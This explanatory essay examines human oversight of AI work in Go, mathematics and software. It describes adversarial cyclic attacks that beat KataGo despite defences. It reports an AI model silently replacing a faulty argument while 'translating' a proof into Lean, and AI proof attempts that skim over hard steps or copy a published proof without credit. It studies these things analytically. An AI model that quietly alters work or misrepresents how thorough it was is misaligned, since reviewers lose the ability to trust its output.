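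Convolutional networks therefore can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against a copy of itself has an opponent that misjudges the same positions, so neither learns to exploit a badly defended ring.

A full defence may still be possible. Each defence increased the computing power needed for an attack, and a network can learn to resist a particular attack with relatively little. In the nine-round contest, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. A faster way of finding varied attacks might let developers train against enough of them to protect the program. Still, people learn to handle the whole family of cyclic attacks from a short explanation, whereas KataGo's networks had trouble with each new variation even after training on many examples of earlier ones.

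### Should anyone call these programs superhuman?

The LessWrong post argues that Go programs are probably not superhuman, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman because it ordinarily plays far better than the best professionals. They agree about what happened in the games but disagree about whether "superhuman" should describe a program's typical game or its worst one.

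A match in July 2026 shows how far ahead of humans KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in every game, a head start worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He lost the first game after his estimated chance of winning had passed 99%, then won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought even a six-stone handicap might be necessary, so apparently even people who follow Go closely misjudged how far ahead the program was.

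The conditions helped Shin Jin-seo. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns. He also thought KataGo took too few risks when behind, and it starts a handicap game behind. He didn't claim that he could win regularly on these terms. Before the match, he said that winning an even game against AI is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

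Reports of the match describe normal, if cautious, Go. In the second game, for example, he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board early and left less room for complications. The world's best player therefore needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three by normal means, while an amateur using the cyclic attack could give a version of KataGo nine stones and win. (The amateur faced an older version, from before most of the training against cyclic attacks.)

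"Superhuman" seems a fair description of how KataGo plays in ordinary games, but it is misleading if people take it to mean that the program never makes losing mistakes a human would avoid. Tseng and colleagues use the absence of such mistakes as one test of robustness, and all their defended programs failed it.

How much this weakness matters in practice depends on the opponent. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts played against it and analyzed games with it for years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the cyclic weakness before they trained a program to look for weaknesses. Someone who uses KataGo to review normal games may never see a position where the weakness matters, which supports the view that such gaps appear only against an opponent trained to find them.

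Once the attack had been discovered and published, a human could use it without a trained adversary, so the need for a specialised opponent no longer protected KataGo. It is worrying for evaluators that years of expert use and an enormous number of self-play games failed to reveal a mistake that an amateur can recognise.

### Why a good average hides a local weakness

A simple model by the economist Joshua Gans helps to explain how this can happen. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places all possible questions along a line and supposes that an AI system knows the right answer only at scattered points. Between two known points, a and b, it has to estimate. If the true answer wanders randomly between them, the expected squared error at a question x is:

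error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap of length X, it is X/6.

Gans compares the AI system to a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans would expect an average error of 5/6 (about 0.83), while the walker experiences 6.8/6 (about 1.13). The difference is larger when the known points are scattered completely at random, because a typical question then falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

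A better AI system has more known points. If developers double the number of pylons, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and every error halves, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. In this model, progress makes the system more reliable everywhere but no more even.

Gans is concerned with ordinary users, but it is easy to add an attacker who goes straight to the middle of the longest span instead of walking at random. The error there is X/4, which is 2 for the 8-metre span and nearly 1.8 times the walker's average error. Doubling the pylons halves both errors, so the ratio stays the same.

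In Gans's model, users run into the long gaps more often than they would expect, but ordinary Go players almost never run into KataGo's gaps. Self-play covers the positions that normal games tend to produce, so the network is reliable in those games. This makes its average performance even less informative. Suppose a dangerous type of position arises in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. A tester who examines 1,000 games has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and will probably report a nearly perfect record.

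In the model, people who have an accurate signal of how reliable the system is on each question can use the system where it is dependable and do without it elsewhere. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning looks like such a signal and is useful in normal games. But during a cyclic attack, the estimate stays above 99% while KataGo is losing the position, so a person who relied on it would have little warning of the failure.

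### Judging a game and judging a move

As with chess, people can still tell which Go program won a game, but individual moves are much harder to judge. Professionals can't fully explain many moves programs choose, so they usually check a move by running a program on it. This also affects how they play against programs. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program leaves one of its unsettled groups undefended, a human opponent can be almost certain that it has a reply ready. That assumption is normally sensible, but in a cyclic attack KataGo leaves its ring undefended and has no reply.

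People have nonetheless learned a great deal from the programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 continuations, then compared the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won and other strong programs appeared.

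Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before the programs appeared, the first move that departed from every earlier recorded game scored about 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves. Afterwards, it scored about 0.09 points lower.

Players could have produced much of this by memorising what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tested that in several ways:

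- About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved as well.
- Quality rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have reached a position new to the records by move 21.
- Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the programs' preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no help.

The evidence suggests that professionals learned something more general than lists of moves, though the study covers only the first 60 moves of a game.

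*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 15 million moves from nearly 70,000 professional games played between 2003 and 2021. It focuses on standard patterns, the established sequences that players use in a corner early in the game. Old favourites quickly disappeared after Leela, the first strong program available to the public, came out in February 2017. One pattern that professionals had almost never played soon accounted for 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been 8 to 13% for years, rose to as much as 37%.

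The strongest players changed their play most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs give no reasons, so a player needs great skill to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up. The figures would look the same if the best players simply copied more diligently. Either way, professionals who all learn from the same few programs may share the programs' mistakes.

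Programs may become able to explain their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points to recent work on models that do this in English, though a learner would still need a way to tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds right. Another approach is to extract ideas from a program and teach them. Researchers did this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, in a study published in *PNAS* in 2025, and four chess grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated its ideas. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that experts can learn at least some of what a program has discovered.

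People have learned from Go programs but still don't play as well as they do. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used professional games from 1980 to 2026 to measure how strongly fights in different parts of the board depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have left more of these connected fights unresolved, which makes their games more like those of the programs. The increase began around 2008, so AlphaGo can't be the whole explanation. But in evenly balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily with the number of unresolved fights, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

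Nearly all these measurements depend on a program's evaluations. Shin and colleagues use KataGo to evaluate human moves, and Cerioli and colleagues use it to estimate who controls each part of the board. This is reasonable in Go because a program that misjudged ordinary positions would lose games, and anyone can count the score. In a field with no final score, the same rise in measured quality might show only that experts had come to agree with the AI.

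Final scores also test a program only in the positions that arise. KataGo won for years without meeting an opponent who knew how to attack a ring. Even a novice can learn to defend a ring, so people could have recognised KataGo's mistake, but nobody had produced a game in which it made that mistake.

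## Mathematics: what a machine-checked proof leaves for people to judge

A proof covers every case of a theorem, provided every step is correct, whereas a Go program's record covers only the games it has played. Mathematicians have traditionally checked the steps by reading them. In 2026 AI systems began producing hundreds of research-level proofs, some too dense for most specialists to follow, and software took over part of the checking. How much is left for people to judge depends on what the software checks.

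### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Producing a machine-checked proof takes several steps:

1. The author, who may be a person or an AI system, defines every object involved. Mathlib, a large library that mathematicians have built together, already defines familiar ones such as prime numbers and derivatives, and authors can add their own.
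2. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement. Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from 1742, would read roughly: for every whole number n, if n is even and n > 2, then there are primes p and q with p + q = n.
3. The author writes a proof. This can be a short list of instructions, which Lean expands into a full argument with every inference spelled out.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the full argument. It confirms that each step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already checked or from an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof.
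5. A command prints the list of axioms the theorem depends on.

Most ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on the same three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second allows choosing a member of any nonempty collection, and the third allows grouping related objects and treating them as equal. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026), for example, depends on exactly these three.

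Authors can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so people can plan a long argument before filling in the gaps. A leftover "sorry" is easy to detect because it adds an entry to the theorem's list of axioms. Reservoir's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* describes four theorems about fluid flow whose lists contain the three standard axioms and no such entry.

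If an AI system makes a mistake in a proof, the faulty step fails the kernel's check, however persuasive the accompanying explanation. Users have to trust the kernel, which is why it is small. They can also use the program described in Reservoir's *Comparator*, which checks finished proofs and can repeat the check with a second kernel. Anyone who wants to know whether the theorem holds then has to read only the statement, any new definitions and the list of axioms.

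### A true theorem that says less than it seems to

Suppose someone formalising Goldbach's conjecture puts the word "prime" in the wrong place and writes that for every whole number n, if n is even, n > 2 and n is prime, then there are primes p and q with p + q = n. An even number greater than 2 is divisible by 2, so it can't be prime, and no number meets all three conditions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the proof takes only a few lines. Lean accepts it, with no "sorry" and no unusual axioms. The kernel has made no mistake, because the statement is true, but it is true only because no number meets its conditions.

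A simple test for this slip is to ask Lean to prove that at least one number meets the conditions. The number 4 meets the correct conditions, but no number meets the faulty ones. Some other slips pass this test. For example, Mathlib defines division by zero as zero so that division always has an answer. On paper, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but in Lean x = 0 does, so Lean will accept a proof that such a number exists.

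Even careful projects have slips that are harder to see. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, describe one from Flyspeck, the project that formalised a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal balls. The theorem limits how much of a sphere of radius r the balls can fill:

density ≤ π/√18 + c/r

The intended theorem has a single constant c that works for every packing. In 2017 a reader named Scharf pointed out that the proof allowed a different c for each packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant". Both give the same limit as the sphere grows, about 74%, but only the intended one shows how large the sphere must be for the limit to nearly apply to all packings.

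Using AI to translate ordinary mathematics into Lean adds more risks, including omitted assumptions, reversed implications and weakened conclusions (*FaithSieve*, 2026). Researchers also use AI to catch these errors. In *AIProver* (2026), a model matches each clause of the original theorem to the part of the Lean statement that expresses it, then checks the Lean statement for anything the original doesn't contain. This probably catches many errors, but a model that misinterprets a definition while translating may misinterpret it again while checking.

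### Proofs that experts checked by reading

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected suitably scaled grids to be close to the best arrangement, which would mean that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements that have more such pairs than the grids, by a factor that grows as a power of n.

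The same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians posted a shorter version of the argument that they had checked themselves. Kallel and El Louadi report that the group also traced the argument's main ideas to earlier work, and that Gowers indicated he would recommend the result to one of the field's leading journals. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers by mathematicians that follow from the result. Mathematicians accept this result more firmly than any of OpenAI's other major results in 2026.

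First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tested this kind of expert reading more systematically. Its first batch of problems, in February 2026, was informal. OpenAI was confident in one of its attempts, but experts later judged it incorrect (Digital Watch, *OpenAI model revises proof claim*). For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran all the tests themselves and had experts grade the answers (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

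The organisers collected ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. Each had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and several public AI models had failed to solve it within 30 minutes. The organisers then tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems that university teams had built on public models. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help. One system was missing an answer because of a technical fault, so there were 39 solutions in total.

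Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each solution and gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they were confident enough in a competent mathematician's ability to fix the error that nobody would need to check the fix.

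Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two grades. On two more, the best solution needed major revisions, and on a problem in metric geometry no system made real progress. One solution, to a problem about equations with random noise, took a different route from the human proof and impressed the referees.

The referees also found serious errors. One solution to a probability problem relied on a false lemma. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to it, and the papers cited for the lemma didn't appear to contain it. Another was an attempted proof that the answer to a problem was no, when it was yes. Many solutions covered routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes calling them standard. A tired or inexperienced reader could easily take the detail as a sign that the whole proof was careful.

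In June 2026, specialists could still tell good AI proofs from bad ones in their own fields. The conditions were favourable, since the solutions were limited to 12 pages and the people who set the problems already knew how to solve them. Even so, grading took 30 experts and a two-day meeting at Harvard, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten attempts cost only $117 in total.

### Ten results with Lean proofs

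On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, found by an early version of its Astra model. OpenAI says people wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model then produced a Lean proof of each result. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at commercial rates. OpenAI's staff took responsibility for the results being correct.

The Lean files have no missing steps and rely on the three standard axioms, and anyone can recheck them with a second kernel. Kallel and El Louadi, who work in consulting and management rather than mathematics, found that the statements, which people still have to read, take up 55.6 kilobytes, while the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes, 379 times as much.

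But the statements use many custom definitions instead of Mathlib's. Kallel and El Louadi counted 218 for 38 theorem statements, and a reader has to check that each one matches the term's usual mathematical meaning. The files' review status is listed as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that only AI had checked the statements, though someone at OpenAI may have read them without recording it.

One of the ten results, on Connes's rigidity conjecture, led to a dispute that the Lean proof couldn't settle. The conjecture says that, for certain groups, an algebra built from the group determines the group completely. The Lean statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 definitions of its own. Within a day, someone posted a critique claiming that OpenAI's groups lacked a property the conjecture requires. An OpenAI mathematician rejected the critique, other commentators found an apparent error in it,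 and it seemed to be machine-written. Some people asked language models who was right. After four weeks, Kallel and El Louadi found no sign that a specialist had read the Lean statement and publicly said whether it was the right one.

Later work has partly resolved the matter. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that a researcher named Zhou, with help from an OpenAI model, independently found a pair of groups that also disproves the conjecture. Zhou's pair doesn't confirm OpenAI's claim that there is an infinite family of such groups. Another of the ten concerns the difficulty of a problem related to cryptography. A later paper proves a stronger result, which implies OpenAI's if the two use the same definitions.

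Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main theorem. Their audit is fairly weak evidence, because the assessments come from a project they are involved in, vary in depth and don't always show how much AI contributed. One reviewer found the written argument for the result about Ehrhart's volume conjecture too compressed to verify fully.

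The reviewers made mistakes too. One reviewer accused OpenAI of an error in a formula about quantum games. Software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of losing into the probability of winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula but didn't apply to the one in the paper, and the reviewer withdrew it.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version

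The proof about fluid flow that OpenAI released on 8 September is longer than any of these. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

For comparison, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) starts from a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook. If a research page takes 20 times as much work, the 166-page paper would take 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours, or more than 60 years for one full-time worker.

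According to the theorem, a smooth force can set a still fluid moving so that, in the equations, its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The theorem's statement is unusually easy to judge because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, published an official description in 2000. Proving any one of the several alternatives in that description settles the problem. codeKK's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a copy of the description of OpenAI's Lean files, matches the two main theorems to alternatives C and D, and an expert can compare the texts side by side. Both alternatives allow an outside force, so the theorem doesn't show whether the same thing can happen without one.

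Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the 166-page paper with the Lean version and found that they differ. They first show how this can happen with a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked the model to translate it into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a Lean proof that was valid, although the proof it was supposed to translate was still wrong.

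In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma takes a function F, solves an equation to get a new function N⁻¹F, and limits how large the new function's derivatives can be. If ‖F‖ₘ stands for the largest value that F or any of its first m derivatives reaches, the two versions are:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it estimates an infinite sum by a different method, which needs information about one more derivative of F. The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version involves an additional quantity and uses a different argument to reach a different bound.

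Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But they argue that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper, which needs the same peer review as any other. When the only goal is a proof that Lean accepts, an AI system can use the written argument as a guide and replace whatever doesn't work, including any errors.

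They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem in every case, so no automatic translator can be perfect for all possible texts. An expert can still compare one lemma with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

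*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes one label for cases where the theorem stands but the argument has changed, and another for cases where the Lean file proves a different theorem, which it treats as more serious. Both Navier–Stokes examples concern intermediate steps, so they don't affect the main theorem. They do matter to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper, because Lean hasn't checked the lemma in that form, and to mathematicians learning from the paper, who may be studying steps that nobody has verified.

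### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Nearly every manuscript was the work of a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American.

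Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have Lean proofs. Readers must check the rest, and errors soon showed that this checking was needed. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments or clarify conditions. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs and keeps earlier versions public.

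The claims cover major problems in computer science and algebra. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians, which OpenAI had consulted about the release, hadn't endorsed the findings. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, although Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had asked AI companies to disclose them, among other details.

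Knowing how many problems a model attempted helps readers judge results that have no Lean proof. After the August release, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI hadn't said how many attempts failed. Failed attempts don't affect confidence in a machine-checked theorem. But if a company picks its most convincing unformalised proofs from thousands of attempts, some may have been picked because their mistakes are hard to see.

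The second batch of First Proof needed 30 experts to referee 39 short solutions. The October release has 18 times as many manuscripts, and no comparable group of referees has read them. New manuscripts are arriving much faster than specialists can read them, which limits how many of the unformalised ones mathematicians can check.

### How much reading is left

Formal checking greatly reduces how much people have to read. In the August release, the statements make up 0.26% of the Lean text. The kernel checks a proof no person could follow as reliably as it checks school algebra, so the method should keep working as AI systems improve.

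Machine checking can also find errors that human readers missed. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a tool that uses AI agents and Lean to check statistics papers. Given the uncorrected versions of three published papers, the tool found every error listed in the later corrections, along with other problems that its developers confirmed by hand. The developers have tried it on only seven papers, too few to estimate how often it goes wrong.

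Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can ever replace a person in reading the statement. A computer can compare two formal statements, but to check a formal statement against an informal question, it would first need a formal version of the question. A person would then have to judge whether that version was right. They add that reading a proof also used to be a way to check the statement. For example, anyone who read the proof of the faulty Goldbach theorem would notice that it never adds two primes.

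The argument shows that people have to exercise judgement somewhere, but doing so doesn't always take much work. Once experts agree on a Lean version of a famous problem, everyone can reuse it. Checking is much harder when each new theorem comes with dozens of its own definitions, because it requires a specialist in the subject who also reads Lean, and very few people qualify. OpenAI could have reduced this work in August by using Mathlib's definitions wherever they existed, as Kallel and El Louadi recommend.

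Rechecking a proof can also be harder than it sounds, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that when researchers moved several collections of proofs to a common version, they lost 20% of the theorems in a collection about sphere packing and 67% of a set of solutions to olympiad problems. This doesn't make the lost proofs wrong, but rechecking them requires the versions they were written for.

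### New, important and understood

A correct theorem may already be known. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of those problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions other people had already published (Mentat, *The redemption proof*, 2026). Checking a Lean proof of each would not have caught the mistake, because Lean's kernel checks only whether a proof is valid.

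The August results drew a similar complaint about credit. OpenAI had announced that nobody had made progress on the problems for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the mathematician Stephen Miller recognised a central argument in the sphere-packing proof as one from a 2016 paper he had co-written. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and his colleagues found that a key step in another result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the paper, and he blamed the exaggeration on the publicity. OpenAI changed the wording and planned small updates to the paper.

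First Proof's referees faced the same difficulty. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One copied parts of it almost line by line, including his labels, without citing him. All three still received "minor revisions", because the organisers gave most weight to correctness.

People also have to decide whether a result matters and what others can learn from it. So far, others have learned little from the Navier–Stokes paper because it is so hard to read. But by September, Fournier-Facio had used the method behind one of the August results to build new examples, and Kun and Thom had extended it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as evidence that mathematicians are actively engaging with the argument, although neither follow-up paper checks the original proof line by line.

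ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports a similar view from the panel that advised OpenAI on the October release. The panel says that publication starts a process, and that people need time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences to help with this.

### Which parts of grading mathematics escapes

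Software can check a proof written in Lean, so people don't have to do what looked like the hardest part of grading, deciding whether a long and difficult argument is right. If experts agree on the theorem's statement, they can tell that it is true without being able to follow the proof, let alone find it. Neither a competence limit nor a capacity limit prevents this, and a more capable AI system wouldn't change that. Oversight of correctness hasn't failed for these results, even though AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

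People still have to judge whether the statement that was proved is the right one. This is manageable for a famous problem with an official wording, but easy to get wrong for theorems that come with many new definitions, as the weeks of confusion over Connes's conjecture showed. Judging novelty and credit also takes people who know the literature, but these questions usually have a definite answer that a specialist can find, and AI search could probably help.

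People will probably take longest to judge a result's importance and to understand it, because both emerge as mathematicians use the result, sometimes over many years. If AI systems keep producing results at October's rate, mathematicians may know that thousands of theorems are true before they know which are worth studying.

So far, people have posed most of the problems, having already decided they were worth solving. If a system invented its own definitions and conjectures, experts would have no earlier wording to compare its statements against. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they don't yet have a concrete proposal for testing how well AI does it.

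## Software: more code than people can review

Software developers also use programs to check AI work, but their usual check, an automatic test, is much weaker than a machine-checked proof. A test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected answers. It doesn't show whether the code works on other inputs, and it rarely shows whether the code is well designed. So developers have long read one another's code before using it, but AI systems now write code much faster than people can read it.

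### What reading adds to testing

Most teams work with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, shown line by line against the current version. Automatic tests run on each pull request, and a colleague usually reads it, comments, and asks for changes or approves it. The developer can then merge it into the shared code.

Suppose an online shop wants to take 10% off orders over $100. One test checks that a $200 order costs $180, and another checks that a $50 order costs $50. Code that gives the discount on every order over $60 would pass both tests. So would code that calculates the price correctly but saves each customer's card number in a file that all the staff can open. A careful reader could catch both mistakes, and might also notice that the shop already has a discount function elsewhere. After a review, at least two people also know how the code works.

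### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how code review changed at a mid-sized business software company as AI came to write most of its code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

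By April 2026 the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none before the target. This figure depends on the accuracy of the labels, and the researchers couldn't see how the company assigned them. AI use is even harder to measure in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests to open-source AI research projects by the end of its study period. That is a minimum, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace.

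The table shows how the company's output and its review changed.

| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

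Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not account for the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated that AI use had multiplied output by about 1.5, based on comparing each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month. The typical pull request got bigger, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

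The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. It would be surprising if reviewers had read twice as many pull requests with the same care and found nothing more to say. However, a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a good small change may need no comment.

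When people reviewed AI-authored code, they seem to have taken it seriously. These pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision. The company kept up mostly by sending fewer changes through careful review. Among merged pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase. That threshold peaked at 114 hours, then fell to about 73 in 2026.

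Evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. In the AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from contributors who run fleets of AI agents.

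Review counts can also overstate human oversight. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects and found similar overall levels of human participation. But people more often wrote instructions to an AI agent on the AI-written ones, and fewer of those had reviews by people alone. A comment such as "now fix the failing test" counts as human activity even if its author hasn't read the code.

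### Did the code get worse?

He and colleagues checked whether lighter review let more bad code through by looking at reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, usually because something went wrong. Reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. They also checked whether developers had to repair AI-authored code soon after merging it. In the two weeks after a merge, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code.

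These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which many people would have predicted when a third of changes went in without human review. They are much weaker evidence about slower problems, because reverts only reflect faults that somebody noticed, and the researchers had no data on outages, security holes or how hard the code had become to change. The company may also have used AI more for safer changes.

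The merge rate is hard to interpret. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, but the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. And if reviewers approve changes more readily, a steady merge rate shows only that the changes passed review.

The company also had nearly ideal conditions for using AI, with unlimited tools and many new projects. Developers who adopted AI gained much less in the company's older code, where a change is more likely to have side effects that nobody remembers.

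### Much more code, a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matched developers who used AI tools with others who didn't and compared their commits (saved sets of changes). Tools that complete the line a developer is typing raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

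The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise in coding led to 50% more projects and only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. According to IT Brew, agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. In four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

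They attribute this to human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. A standard formula with that elasticity, which gives the two equal weight purely for illustration, is:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by no more than 26%, because human effort would still limit output.

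These human tasks include review, but also deciding what to build, agreeing on it with colleagues and finding customers. The study can't show how much of the delay comes from review, but it suggests that a lot of AI-written code hasn't yet reached anyone it could harm.

### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Jarred Sumner created it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes using an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler, the program that turns code into a form computers can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun.

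Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and Sumner merged the result after 11 days in May. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

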